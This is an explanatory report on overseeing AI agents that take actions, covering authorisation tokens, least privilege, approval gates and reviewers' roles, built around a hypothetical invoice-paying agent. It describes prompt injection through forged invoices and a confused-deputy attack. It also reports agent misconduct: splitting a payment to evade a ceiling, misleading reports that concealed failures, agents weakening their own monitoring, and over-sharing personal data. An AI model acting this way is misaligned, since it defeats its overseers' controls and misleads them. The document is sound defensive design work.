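# Overseeing AI agents that take actions: authorisation, reversibility, audit and the competence of overseers

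## What it means to oversee software that acts

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. A tool is another program the agent can call on, for instance to read a file, change a record or make a payment. With the right tools, an agent can pay an invoice that a chatbot could only explain, so overseeing an agent means overseeing actions as well as words. The overseer is the person with the duty and the power to limit, approve, stop, correct or review what the agent does. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

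There is no generally accepted definition of "AI agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises a model directing its own process and tool use. This ambiguity causes practical problems. In a study by Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

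Much of the practical guidance comes from Singapore. In January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a guide for organisations that deploy agents. It reissued the framework in May as version 1.5, with company case studies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In October, the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for agents, as Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

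### From an instruction to a payment

Suppose a company hands the routine work of its accounts department to an agent. The agent can take five actions: read an invoice, match it to a purchase order, change a supplier's bank details, schedule a payment, and email the supplier. One morning an employee tells it to pay the invoices that arrived overnight.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains how such a sentence takes effect. The process for a single payment would run as follows.

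1. The company's application sends the model the employee's instruction, together with a description of each tool and the inputs that the tool accepts.
2. The model returns a structured request: the name of the payment tool, plus a supplier number, an amount and a date. This request is a tool call. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet.
3. The application takes those values and runs the operation, which places the payment in the company's banking software. Here the effect occurs.
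4. The application sends the result, a confirmation or an error, back to the model along with the earlier conversation.
5. The model either issues another tool call, perhaps an email to the supplier, or finishes. The loop repeats for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.

The model itself executes nothing. Between the second step and the third, the company's own code holds the model's request and can check it, pass it to a person, or refuse it. Most controls that operate before an agent acts are applied at this point.

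Some tools can act before the customer has a chance to approve the action. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the customer's application usually receives information about what those tools did only afterwards. Anyone who wants to approve actions in advance therefore needs to find out where each tool runs. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. However, it does not prescribe how users interact with the tools, so whether anyone gets the chance to refuse depends on whoever builds the application.

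### What the agent can do, and how freely

An agent's action space is easy to confuse with its autonomy. The action space is the set of actions the agent is technically able to take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself what to do within that space. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's permission to write to supplier records, the agent's action space shrinks, because it can no longer change bank details whatever anyone tells it. Having a clerk confirm every use of its five tools would instead reduce its autonomy and leave its action space unchanged.

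How much an agent can do need not match how freely it acts. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but has only a calculator to work with. The World Economic Forum (2025) makes the same point by contrasting a robot vacuum cleaner, which has little authority and moderate autonomy, with a personal assistant that works across a user's accounts. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision. A very capable model can sit inside an agent that must consult its user before every step, so better models do not by themselves oblige a company to supervise less.

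IMDA uses the distinction to assess risk. It treats the scope of an agent's actions as one factor in how bad a failure would be, and autonomy as one factor in how likely a failure is. A company worried about the worst case should therefore look first at the agent's tools. This is hardest with a "computer use" agent, which operates a desktop and browser as a person would. Its action space is whatever a person could do at that machine, which is too much to put in a short list.

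NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation determines what that user or process may do, and one of the definitions in NIST's *authorization* entry is a right or permission to access a system resource. When the invoice agent connects to the supplier database, the database first checks that the connection comes from this agent, and then checks whether the agent may edit the bank-account field.

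Both checks can succeed while the action is wrong. A forged invoice with a new account number can lead a correctly identified agent to make a permitted change that benefits a thief. Agents also complicate the checks because they usually act for somebody else. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, so that an approval can be traced to the person who gave it.

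### Why checking answers is not enough

A chatbot's wrong answer causes harm only if a reader believes it and acts on it, so the reader is a safeguard, though an unreliable one. Some agents keep this safeguard. IMDA describes a system at the Bank of Singapore that reads clients' financial documents and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. Staff check the memo and make the decision, so reviewing the system's work still largely means reviewing text. An agent that schedules payments acts without waiting for a reader, and the money may have gone by the time someone looks at its closing message.

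Errors also accumulate across actions. Suppose each of the five invoice actions is right 99 times in 100, and mistakes are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95%, so about 49 in 1,000 invoices would contain at least one error. Real mistakes are often not independent, which can make them harder to see. If the agent misreads the supplier's name, it may match the invoice to the wrong order, pay the wrong firm and send that firm a confirmation, and each step will be consistent with the one before. IMDA gives a similar example from supply chains, in which one invented stock figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

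An agent's final report is weak evidence that none of this happened. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's operations while it runs, and that reviewing outputs alone will not reliably catch errors.

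Reviewers have too much to assess. Those 1,000 invoices involve 5,000 actions, and a reviewer who spent half a minute on each would need almost 42 hours, more than a working week, to look at them all once. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, so their own remedy will be hard to apply unless people have less to review. Singapore's financial regulator starts from the same premise. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a scheme for agents that work at speeds "beyond practical human oversight". Firms have tried it out in payments and other areas. Checkpoints verify and record each proposed action before it runs, and hold it to limits that people set beforehand. Software therefore examines every action, and people deal with whatever the rules cannot settle.

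### Which of the five actions are dangerous

When the invoice agent schedules a payment for a future date, someone has time to cancel it. Scheduling a payment still deserves care, and it looks like the most dangerous of the agent's actions because money leaves the company.

Changing a supplier's bank details determines where every later payment to that supplier goes. Anyone can type the old number back in, but that does not bring back money already sent. Of the five actions, this one probably has the widest gap between how it looks, which is a clerical edit to one field in one record, and what it can do. The order of events also matters, because a payment that would be routine to an account on file for years is not routine an hour after the account was changed.

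The company cannot unsend an email to the supplier, and that email can disclose confidential data or promise a date or a sum. IMDA uses outgoing email as its example of an action that is hard to reverse, and rescheduling a meeting as one that is easy to reverse.

Reading and matching can cause harm even though they move no money. A wrong match does so through the later steps that rely on it. Reading is risky because an invoice comes from outside the company and its text goes straight into the model. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection, and so use the reading step to steer the other four actions.

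### Four degrees of human involvement

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA draws on their work but uses four levels, with no separate one for the consultant, who gives the agent advice and preferences and can pause it, but may be unable to take over the work directly.

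| Degree | What the person does | The invoice agent at this degree |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, person operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk confirms each match, each change of details, each payment and each email |
| Agent and person work together | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent matches invoices; the clerk approves all payments and handles a disputed invoice personally |
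| Agent operates, person approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | The agent pays routine invoices; large payments and failed matches wait for the clerk |
| Agent operates, person observes | Approves nothing beforehand, but may audit afterwards | The agent runs the whole process; someone examines a sample of payments later |

A company can choose different rows for different actions by the same agent. It could let the invoice agent read and match freely, hold payments above a threshold, and require a person to approve every change of bank details. Singapore's digital ministry supports this kind of mixture. It told Parliament in May that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions go ahead without human review (MDDI, 2026). That would rule out the bottom row for changes of bank details but still allow it for reading invoices.

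The table shows who decides but not how hard the decisions are, a limitation for which Mitchell and colleagues criticise scales of this type. A person in the third row handles fewer decisions than a person in the first, but the work is not necessarily lighter. Each request arrives without the context that comes from doing the job, so the approver has to reconstruct what the agent was trying to do, what it has already done and what will happen if they approve. How often people manage this is a question for experiment.

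### The jobs inside "the human in the loop"

Discussions of oversight often reduce all of this to a demand for a "human in the loop", but a company that says it has one has not specified what that person does. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish at least three origins of the phrase: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training. In the Model Context Protocol, it means little more than someone who can refuse a tool call. European law requires much more, including the ability to monitor, interpret and override.

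Overseeing the invoice agent involves at least five jobs, done at different times. Someone sets limits before the agent runs. The finance director, for example, might decide that it may pay only suppliers already on file, and only up to a certain sum per day. Someone else approves individual actions during the run. For example, a clerk who sees a request to change an account number telephones the supplier on a number the company already had.

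Monitoring also happens during the run, but it concerns patterns that no single request reveals, such as forty changes of bank details in a morning when two is usual. The person monitoring needs a view of all the agent's work and the authority to pause it, and approvers seldom have either.

Incident response starts once something has gone wrong. The responder must be able to cut off the agent's access within minutes and know whom to call at the bank and how long a payment remains recoverable. A clerk who is excellent at spotting false invoices may not know how to do any of this.

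IMDA's account of PwC Singapore shows one way to divide the work of oversight. For a system that drafts sections of internal reports, the firm made one person accountable for whether the use was appropriate, had a technology-risk team advise on access rights and controls, made the developers responsible for guardrails and monitoring, and had subject specialists approve each draft. That may be enough for drafts, but an agent that pays suppliers also needs named people responsible for incidents and audit.

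The auditor samples the payments last, perhaps months later, to establish what the agent did, on whose authority, and whether the person who approved each payment had good grounds. The audit covers human decisions as well as the software's, so the clerk who approved the payments should not audit them.

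## How an agent's authority is defined and enforced

An auditor can trace a payment to somebody's authority only if the company defined that authority precisely before the agent ran. The instruction "pay last night's invoices" is too vague because it doesn't specify which suppliers the agent may pay, up to what sum or until when, and the banking software can't check it. The company needs an authorisation boundary, a limit on what the agent may do, in a form that software can enforce. Setting this boundary means deciding how much to delegate, which is to pass some of a principal's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another. The usual guide is least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

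### From the accounts manager to the bank

In a well-designed system, four steps connect the principal to the action.

1. The company registers the agent and gives it an identity of its own.
2. Someone with authority over payments, here the accounts manager, delegates part of that authority to the agent.
3. An authorisation server, the program that administers permissions, issues a token. This is a short piece of signed data that lists what its holder may do.
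4. The agent's application attaches the token to each tool call. The server behind the tool checks the token, then performs the action or refuses.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says that users commonly give an agent their own password. If a clerk gives an agent the password to a supplier database, the database cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk, and the clerk can plausibly deny having made any particular change. Running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account causes the same problem.

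IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The identity should belong to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and a central system should issue it, so that the company can find and remove identities it no longer needs. Records should also show the capacity in which the agent acted, because the same agent may work independently overnight and on behalf of a named clerk during the day.

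A stored password is a poor proof of identity for software, since anyone who copies it can use it. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard that avoids stored secrets by giving identities to running programs, which it calls "workloads". When the invoice agent starts, software that implements the standard checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on and which system account launched it. If these match the company's register, the software issues a short-lived, signed identity document and renews it while the agent runs. The document proves which program is running, but it is no evidence of what the model inside will do next, and it stays valid even when the agent has just read a malicious invoice.

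### What the token carries

OAuth is the usual standard for the second and third steps. Most people have used it to let a website see their calendar. When they approve the request, the site receives an access token instead of their password. The token has one or more scopes, which are labels for kinds of access, such as "read invoices" or "make payments".

Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. NIST warns that agents carry such tokens across networks and tools, and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Giving tokens a short lifetime limits the damage if one is stolen. Proof of possession adds further protection by tying the token to a secret key that stays with the agent. The agent signs each request with the key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens. The guidelines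 cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

The token should also identify both the accounts manager and the agent. An OAuth extension called token exchange supports this. The agent presents one token for the manager and another for itself, and the authorisation server returns a new token with the manager in the "subject" field and the agent in the "actor" field. The payment server can then apply rules about both, and the audit trail can record that the agent acted for the manager. The extension also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the manager. A company that wants accountability should avoid that option and check that its servers read the actor field.

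Scopes are coarse. A scope for making payments covers a payment of any size to anyone. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application specify the type of action, the amount, the currency and the recipient's account in separate fields. With it, the agent could ask for permission to make one payment of £3,200 to one account, and the authorisation server could grant exactly that.

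Some rules depend on facts that keep changing, so they belong on the server rather than in a token. An attribute-based policy stays there and bases permission on properties of the user, the agent, the record and the circumstances. For example, it might allow a payment only if the supplier's account has been on file for 30 days and the invoice matches an open order. Booth and colleagues are considering one standard for such policies, Next Generation Access Control, which can also update a policy when an event occurs. A change to a supplier's bank details could then suspend the agent's right to pay that supplier until somebody confirmed the change.

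### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

Booth and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that OAuth was the main method of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol. The protocol follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. Under the protocol's November 2025 specification, a tool server that an agent reaches over a network directs the agent's application to an authorisation server. The user consents there, and the application receives a token that it must attach to every request. The application must name the tool server it wants the token for, and the tool server must reject any token meant for a different server. The tool server must not pass the agent's token on to another service.

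However, authorisation is optional in the protocol. Tool servers that run on the user's own computer do not follow this procedure and instead take their credentials from their environment, often from the user. The protocol can establish that an application holds a valid token with the right scope, but it has no built-in way to set a payment limit or specify approved suppliers. Whoever builds the payment tool has to write those rules.

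### Where three permissions overlap

Three separate questions determine what the agent should be able to do at any moment, and an action should go ahead only if the answer to each is yes. In the notation of sets, where ∩ means "the overlap of", the rule is:

effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent's role allows ∩ what the task needs

| | Accounts manager | Agent's role | This morning's task | Effective permission |
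|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single payment | £20,000 | £5,000 | £8,000 | £5,000 |
| Change bank details | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Read supplier contracts | Own department's only | All | Those behind last night's invoices | Own department's, if behind last night's invoices |

For sums of money, the overlap is the lowest figure, so the £8,000 invoice falls outside the agent's authority and goes to a person.

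The first term stops employees from using an agent to get around their own limits. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to authorise an agent to do more than they are authorised to do themselves. The term does not apply when an agent runs on a schedule without a user, so the company has to define the role more tightly.

The hardest part of applying least privilege is specifying what the task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Paying invoices is repetitive, so the accounts manager can estimate fairly well which permissions an agent needs for it. But an agent investigating a software fault decides what to do as it goes. If its permissions are too narrow, it will keep stopping to ask for more, and if they are wide enough to prevent that, they may not restrict it much.

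### A policy for the invoice agent

The accounts manager's policy for one day might read as follows. The payment server refuses anything that the policy does not list.

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The invoice agent, on behalf of the accounts manager |
| May read | Invoices that arrived overnight, and the orders they refer to |
| May pay | Suppliers on the approved list, to the account recorded there |
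| Payment ceiling | £5,000 for each payment and £40,000 in total |
| May email | Suppliers on the list, at the address on file, to confirm a payment |
| Expiry | 18:00 today |
| Right to delegate | None |

At 10:15 the agent asks to pay £3,200 to Harrow Paper, an approved supplier, into the account on file. It has already scheduled £11,000 of payments that day. The server checks that the token is genuine and current, that it names this agent and this manager, and that the payee and account match the list. The amount is below £5,000 and the new total would be £14,200. The server schedules the payment.

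At 10:40 the agent asks to pay Harrow Paper another £1,900, this time to an account number printed on a new invoice. The supplier, amount and time all satisfy the policy, but the account does not match, so the server refuses the payment. The server never reads the invoice, so how convincing it is does not affect the decision.

At 11:05 the invoice agent starts a second agent to speed up the work and gives it the token. The second agent asks to pay £900 to an approved supplier. The policy forbids this because the invoice agent has no right to delegate, but whether the server refuses depends on the kind of token. If any holder can use the token, the request looks the same as one from the invoice agent and the payment goes through. If the token requires proof of possession, the second agent cannot sign the request unless it also has the invoice agent's key. The company therefore cannot enforce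 the last line of the policy until it has chosen a suitable token.

The £40,000 total needs similar care, because a token cannot keep a running count. Suppose the agent has already scheduled £38,000 and sends two requests for £1,500 at once. Each alone would bring the total to £39,500, so a server that checks both before recording either will allow £41,000. The server has to reserve the first sum before it checks the second. Testers can easily miss this problem, since each request passes when tried by itself.

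### Limits in software and limits in a prompt

The manager could instead write in the agent's instructions that it must never pay more than £5,000 or use an account that is not on file. This takes a minute and needs no programmer. But the limit then depends on the model interpreting the rule correctly, continuing to apply it through a long task, and giving it more weight than anything in the invoices. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits that work by fixed logic, particularly for riskier actions. It also observes that users tend to write such instructions differently, whereas a rule in the system is the same for everyone.

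IMDA describes a trial in which Google and several Singapore government agencies tested computer-use agents. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, included personal details that the application did not need in a significant number of cases. Its reasoning sometimes rested on the assumption that the details were relevant, or that it had to use everything it had received. Another agent, which tested outside chatbots, sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to. IMDA gives no rates for either failure, so the trial does not show how common they are.

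The two failures call for different remedies. A list of permitted websites would stop the second agent regardless of what it had read. A fixed rule for which personal details are relevant to an application is much harder to write, and the testers suggested more specific instructions for that. IMDA accepts that a model-based safeguard can work best where a risk is hard to define in advance. The invoice agent's emails are an example. Software can easily restrict who receives them, but noticing that a polite sentence has promised payment by Friday takes some understanding of language.

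A software limit in one tool also does not restrict other ways of taking the same action. If the invoice agent can run code on a machine that holds the company's banking password, it may be able to bypass the payment tool and its ceiling. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding credentials that somebody forgot to remove. In another of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD deals with part of this problem by confining agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's product by default, so that they cannot act freely across MSD's other systems.

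### Static scopes, shared agents and sub-agents

IMDA points out that most authorisation systems fix their scopes in advance, while an agent's needs and the risks around it change during a task. Suppose the company discovers at 10:30 that a supplier is fraudulent and removes it from the approved list. If the agent's token contains a copy of the list, the agent can still pay the supplier until 18:00. Keeping the list on the server solves this, but every payment then requires a lookup. The agent may also have a good reason to do something that its token does not cover. SpruceID, a digital identity company that sent comments to NIST, proposes that the agent then ask a person or another authorised agent for more authority. The request should make sense on its own, so that someone who has not followed the task can judge it.

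Sharing an agent among several users causes a different problem. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that authentication systems are generally designed for one individual at a time, but an agent may act for several principals within a single task. Suppose the accounts and personnel departments share an agent. If it holds both departments' permissions, an accounts clerk can use it to look up salaries. If it holds only the permissions the departments have in common, it is of little use to either. It is better to obtain a separate token for each request, limited to the permissions of the person who made it. However, an agent that has read the salary file for a personnel manager may keep a figure in memory and later repeat it to a clerk without reopening the file, so no access check takes place.

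South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats repeated delegation along a chain of sub-agents as a separate use case from agents with several users. In general, each agent in the chain should pass on no more authority than it has, and preferably less. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development when NIST wrote in August, are meant to make this narrowing possible by carrying the details of the original authorisation along the whole chain.

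Narrowing authority at each link in the chain is not enough to enforce a limit on a total. If the invoice agent had the right to delegate and started four sub-agents, each with a copy of its £40,000 ceiling, together they could spend £160,000 without any of them exceeding its authority. To keep the total to £40,000, they would all have to draw on one shared limit. Under the token exchange standard, a token can list every agent in the chain, but servers must base their decisions only on the user and the current agent. A company that wanted to block any payment in which an outside vendor's agent had taken part would therefore need another mechanism.

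### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case involving a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to alter that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

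A fraudster with no access to the supplier database can turn the invoice agent into the same kind of deputy by sending a forged invoice that leads it to change a supplier's bank details. Prompt injection is one cause of this problem, but an honest mistake can have the same result, as can a tool server that forwards the agent's token to a service the token was never meant for. The Model Context Protocol bans such forwarding partly for this reason.

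One defence is to tie each grant of authority to the specific thing it applies to. A token for the whole day lets the agent pay up to £40,000 to anyone on the list. The agent could instead get a token for each invoice, valid for one payment against one purchase order to the account on file. An attacker who sent a malicious invoice could then misuse at most the value of that order, and the money would still go to the genuine supplier. However, something has to match each invoice to its order, and if the agent does this, an attacker can target that step.

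### Permitted but unwanted

A permitted action can go wrong even when no outsider is involved. A supplier might send the same invoice twice under different numbers, and the agent might pay both without exceeding its limits. Or the agent might find that paying the £8,000 invoice in one go would exceed its ceiling, and schedule two payments of £4,000 instead. The policy allows each payment, although the manager set the ceiling so that a person would look at large invoices. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

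A commenter on NIST's August post argued that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach. That is right, but reach still matters because it determines the largest loss a misunderstanding can cause. A company can also reduce the gap by turning more of its intention into rules. For example, a rule that counts all payments against one order as a single payment would catch the split invoice. But each rule covers only a problem that somebody has thought of. The manager could close almost all of the gap by authorising the amount and account for every payment individually, but would then be doing much of the agent's work.

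Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. If the agent stated a purpose, the server could compare it with the request. For instance, a payment "for order 5512" should not exceed that order's value. The stated purpose would be weaker evidence of what the agent is really doing, since the model that chose the action also wrote the explanation.

### A payroll credential and payment mandates

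Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, combines many of these ideas in the agent that runs its monthly payroll, which IMDA describes in a case study. Before each payroll run, the director of human resources issues the agent a "Verifiable Credential of Intent", a signed authorisation that covers only that cycle. It specifies which employee records the agent can access, the official contribution rates, the limits and categories for expense claims, and the maximum size of the combined bank transfer. The director must declare that maximum, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin, before every run.

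The agent never receives salaries, identity numbers or bank details. They stay inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. The agent works with reference codes instead of employees' identities, and if a claim has a problem, the agent receives the category of the problem but no personal data. The protected area checks every action the agent proposes against the credential, blocks any that are out of scope before they take effect, and logs the attempt.

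This is a strong defence against the agent leaking data, since text planted in an expense claim cannot extract a bank account number that the agent does not have. It is weaker against errors within the limits. If base salaries come to £400,000 and the margin is 5 per cent, the ceiling is £420,000, and an overpayment of up to £20,000 could pass that check in a month without expense claims. The hardware also cannot correct the director's mistakes, so if the credential contains the wrong contribution rate, the system will enforce that rate. The case study shows how such a system can be built, but it provides little evidence of how well the system performs because it reports neither error rates nor the number of blocked actions.

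Payment mandates apply the same approach to shopping. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a mandate is a signed record of what the customer has authorised. If the customer is present, the merchant fixes the contents and price of the basket and the customer signs a Cart Mandate for that purchase. If the customer wants the agent to buy something later, they sign an Intent Mandate in advance, which includes a description in ordinary language and an expiry time and can restrict the merchants and products. A third record, the Payment Mandate, shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

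The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, limits an agent's spending through the payment token that the agent passes to the merchant. The token works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. IMDA lists this protocol among several for agentic commerce and recommends using standard protocols when an agent handles a transaction.

A Cart Mandate leaves little room for misunderstanding, because the customer has seen the exact purchase. An Intent Mandate for "comfortable black shoes under £80" leaves more, because a merchant can verify the signature, the price and the expiry time, but not whether the customer would find the shoes comfortable. For the invoice agent, the closest equivalent to a Cart Mandate would be a signed approval of one invoice, with the amount and account number fixed. The agent could not then redirect the payment,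 but the signature would give no protection if a forged invoice had deceived the person who signed.

### NIST's identity and authorisation project

Many of these problems remain open, and the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST, is planning a project on them. The paper by Booth and colleagues was its starting point. Besides general questions about how companies use agents, it asked for views on five subjects:

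- Identification: what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should be permanent or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software.
- Authentication: what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.
- Authorisation: how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how delegation should work, and whether policies can change when an agent gains new tools. The paper also asked what to do when an agent combines pieces of data into something more sensitive than any of them, which the user may have no right to see.
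- Auditing: how to make records of actions and intentions tamper-proof, and how to connect them to a human authorisation.
- Prompt injection: how to prevent it, and how to limit the damage once it has happened.

The project focuses on agents inside organisations, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Its initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. That is adequate for the invoice agent, but it leaves out the case where a supplier's agent contacts the company's agent to dispute a bill.

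The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE). The page now uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI. The August post, which also drew on the comments, argued that existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE already provide the foundation, and that the most urgent problems are old ones, including shared passwords, long-lived keys and excessive access. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three colleagues (2026), followed on 27 October.

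The centre now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet published a project description, which will come before the laboratory work. It ultimately intends to publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercially available technology. Until then, companies that deploy agents have to assemble their own approach from existing standards.

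## Which actions wait for approval, and from whom

The invoice agent's policy forbids some actions. Others are legitimate but too risky to run unchecked, so the company puts them behind an approval gate, where they wait until a person or an automated checker allows them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked users to approve actions while the agent worked.

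### One request, step by step

Suppose the accounts manager changes the policy so that the agent may propose new bank details for a supplier but needs approval to record them. An invoice from Harrow Paper then arrives with a new account number.

1. **Trigger.** The agent issues a tool call to update the supplier's record. The company's software compares the call with its rules, finds that every change of bank details needs approval, and pauses the call before it reaches the database.
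2. **Request.** The software sends a clerk the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, the invoice that the new number came from, and the payments due to that supplier.
3. **Choice.** The clerk can approve the change, reject it or correct it.
4. **Time limit.** If the clerk has not answered within two hours, the request goes to a deputy, who has another two.
5. **Default.** If neither answers, the software refuses the change and records the refusal.

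IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs or raw data. For high-risk actions, it suggests that the approver also give a written reason. It recommends refusal by default when supervisors can't be reached, or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Harrow Paper may charge for late payment if a request is refused, but that usually costs much less than paying a thief. Where delay is dangerous, as with an agent that cuts off intruders from a network, the company needs someone on call.

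Being able to correct a request is most useful when the action is nearly right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service: a plain confirmation, and a "return of control", in which a person can change the details or add context before the action runs. The software must then run exactly what the person approved. If the agent later changes a detail, such as an account number, it needs a new approval.

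Many requests give the approver too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Prompts that showed a command, but not what it would do to the user's files, contributed to 31 of them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for coding agents. The system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to an approver, and undoes them if the approver refuses. The approver was an AI model, and the test included pairs of tasks in which the same command was harmful in one and harmless in the other. With the reports, the share of harmless tasks that the model blocked fell from 61.8 to 1 per cent, and harmful outcomes fell from 17.6 to 7.8 per cent.

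It is not known whether people would gain as much, but the principle also applies to the invoice agent. The clerk can see what is at stake much more easily from "The next three payments, £14,000 in total, will go to an account that first appeared today" than from "Update supplier record 5512".

### What should trigger a request

IMDA suggests four triggers for approval. The broadest is high stakes, which covers edits to sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and anything that may create legal liability. Irreversibility covers permanent deletion, outgoing messages and payments. If the company applied these two triggers literally, every payment and email from the invoice agent would need approval, so it has to refine them. It might let the agent send standard confirmations to addresses on file without approval, but hold any email the agent has composed freely.

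Unusual behaviour is the third trigger. IMDA's examples are an agent that opens a database unrelated to its work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the invoice agent, an equivalent could be a payment three times a supplier's usual amount. This rule catches problems below any fixed ceiling, but it needs a payment history, which a new supplier lacks, and it misses fraudulent requests for the usual amount.

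The fourth trigger is any condition the user sets, such as a purchase above a certain sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that software can learn such thresholds, for example by no longer asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is reasonable for searches but would be dangerous for payments, because a user who approved requests without reading them would teach the software to stop asking.

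*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which software first applies the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow them, and refers everything else to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore waits for approval. If the company listed only the actions that need approval, an unanticipated action would run without it.

A person can also oversee an agent by watching it work, as well as by approving its actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. It also asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences and declined some high-risk tasks.

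### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads each request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. IMDA reports that before the launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

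| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | The agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | The agent investigates and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve it before anything runs |
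| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work, and the agent does not touch it |

Out of 1,000 tickets, engineers would therefore review 300 proposals and handle 100 tickets themselves. Asking whether review is feasible, in addition to the usual questions about severity and reversibility, stops a company from relying on an approval that nobody has time to carry out properly.

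The scheme has two weak points. It depends on the agent sorting tickets correctly, since a security change that the agent mistakes for a routine access request would skip the engineer. IMDA also treats every Tier 1 action as reversible, but an employee wrongly given access may read files before it is revoked, and that can't be undone. The case shows how a company can divide the work, but IMDA gives no error rates for any tier, so it is unclear how many mistakes the division prevents.

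### Tencent CodeBuddy's permissions

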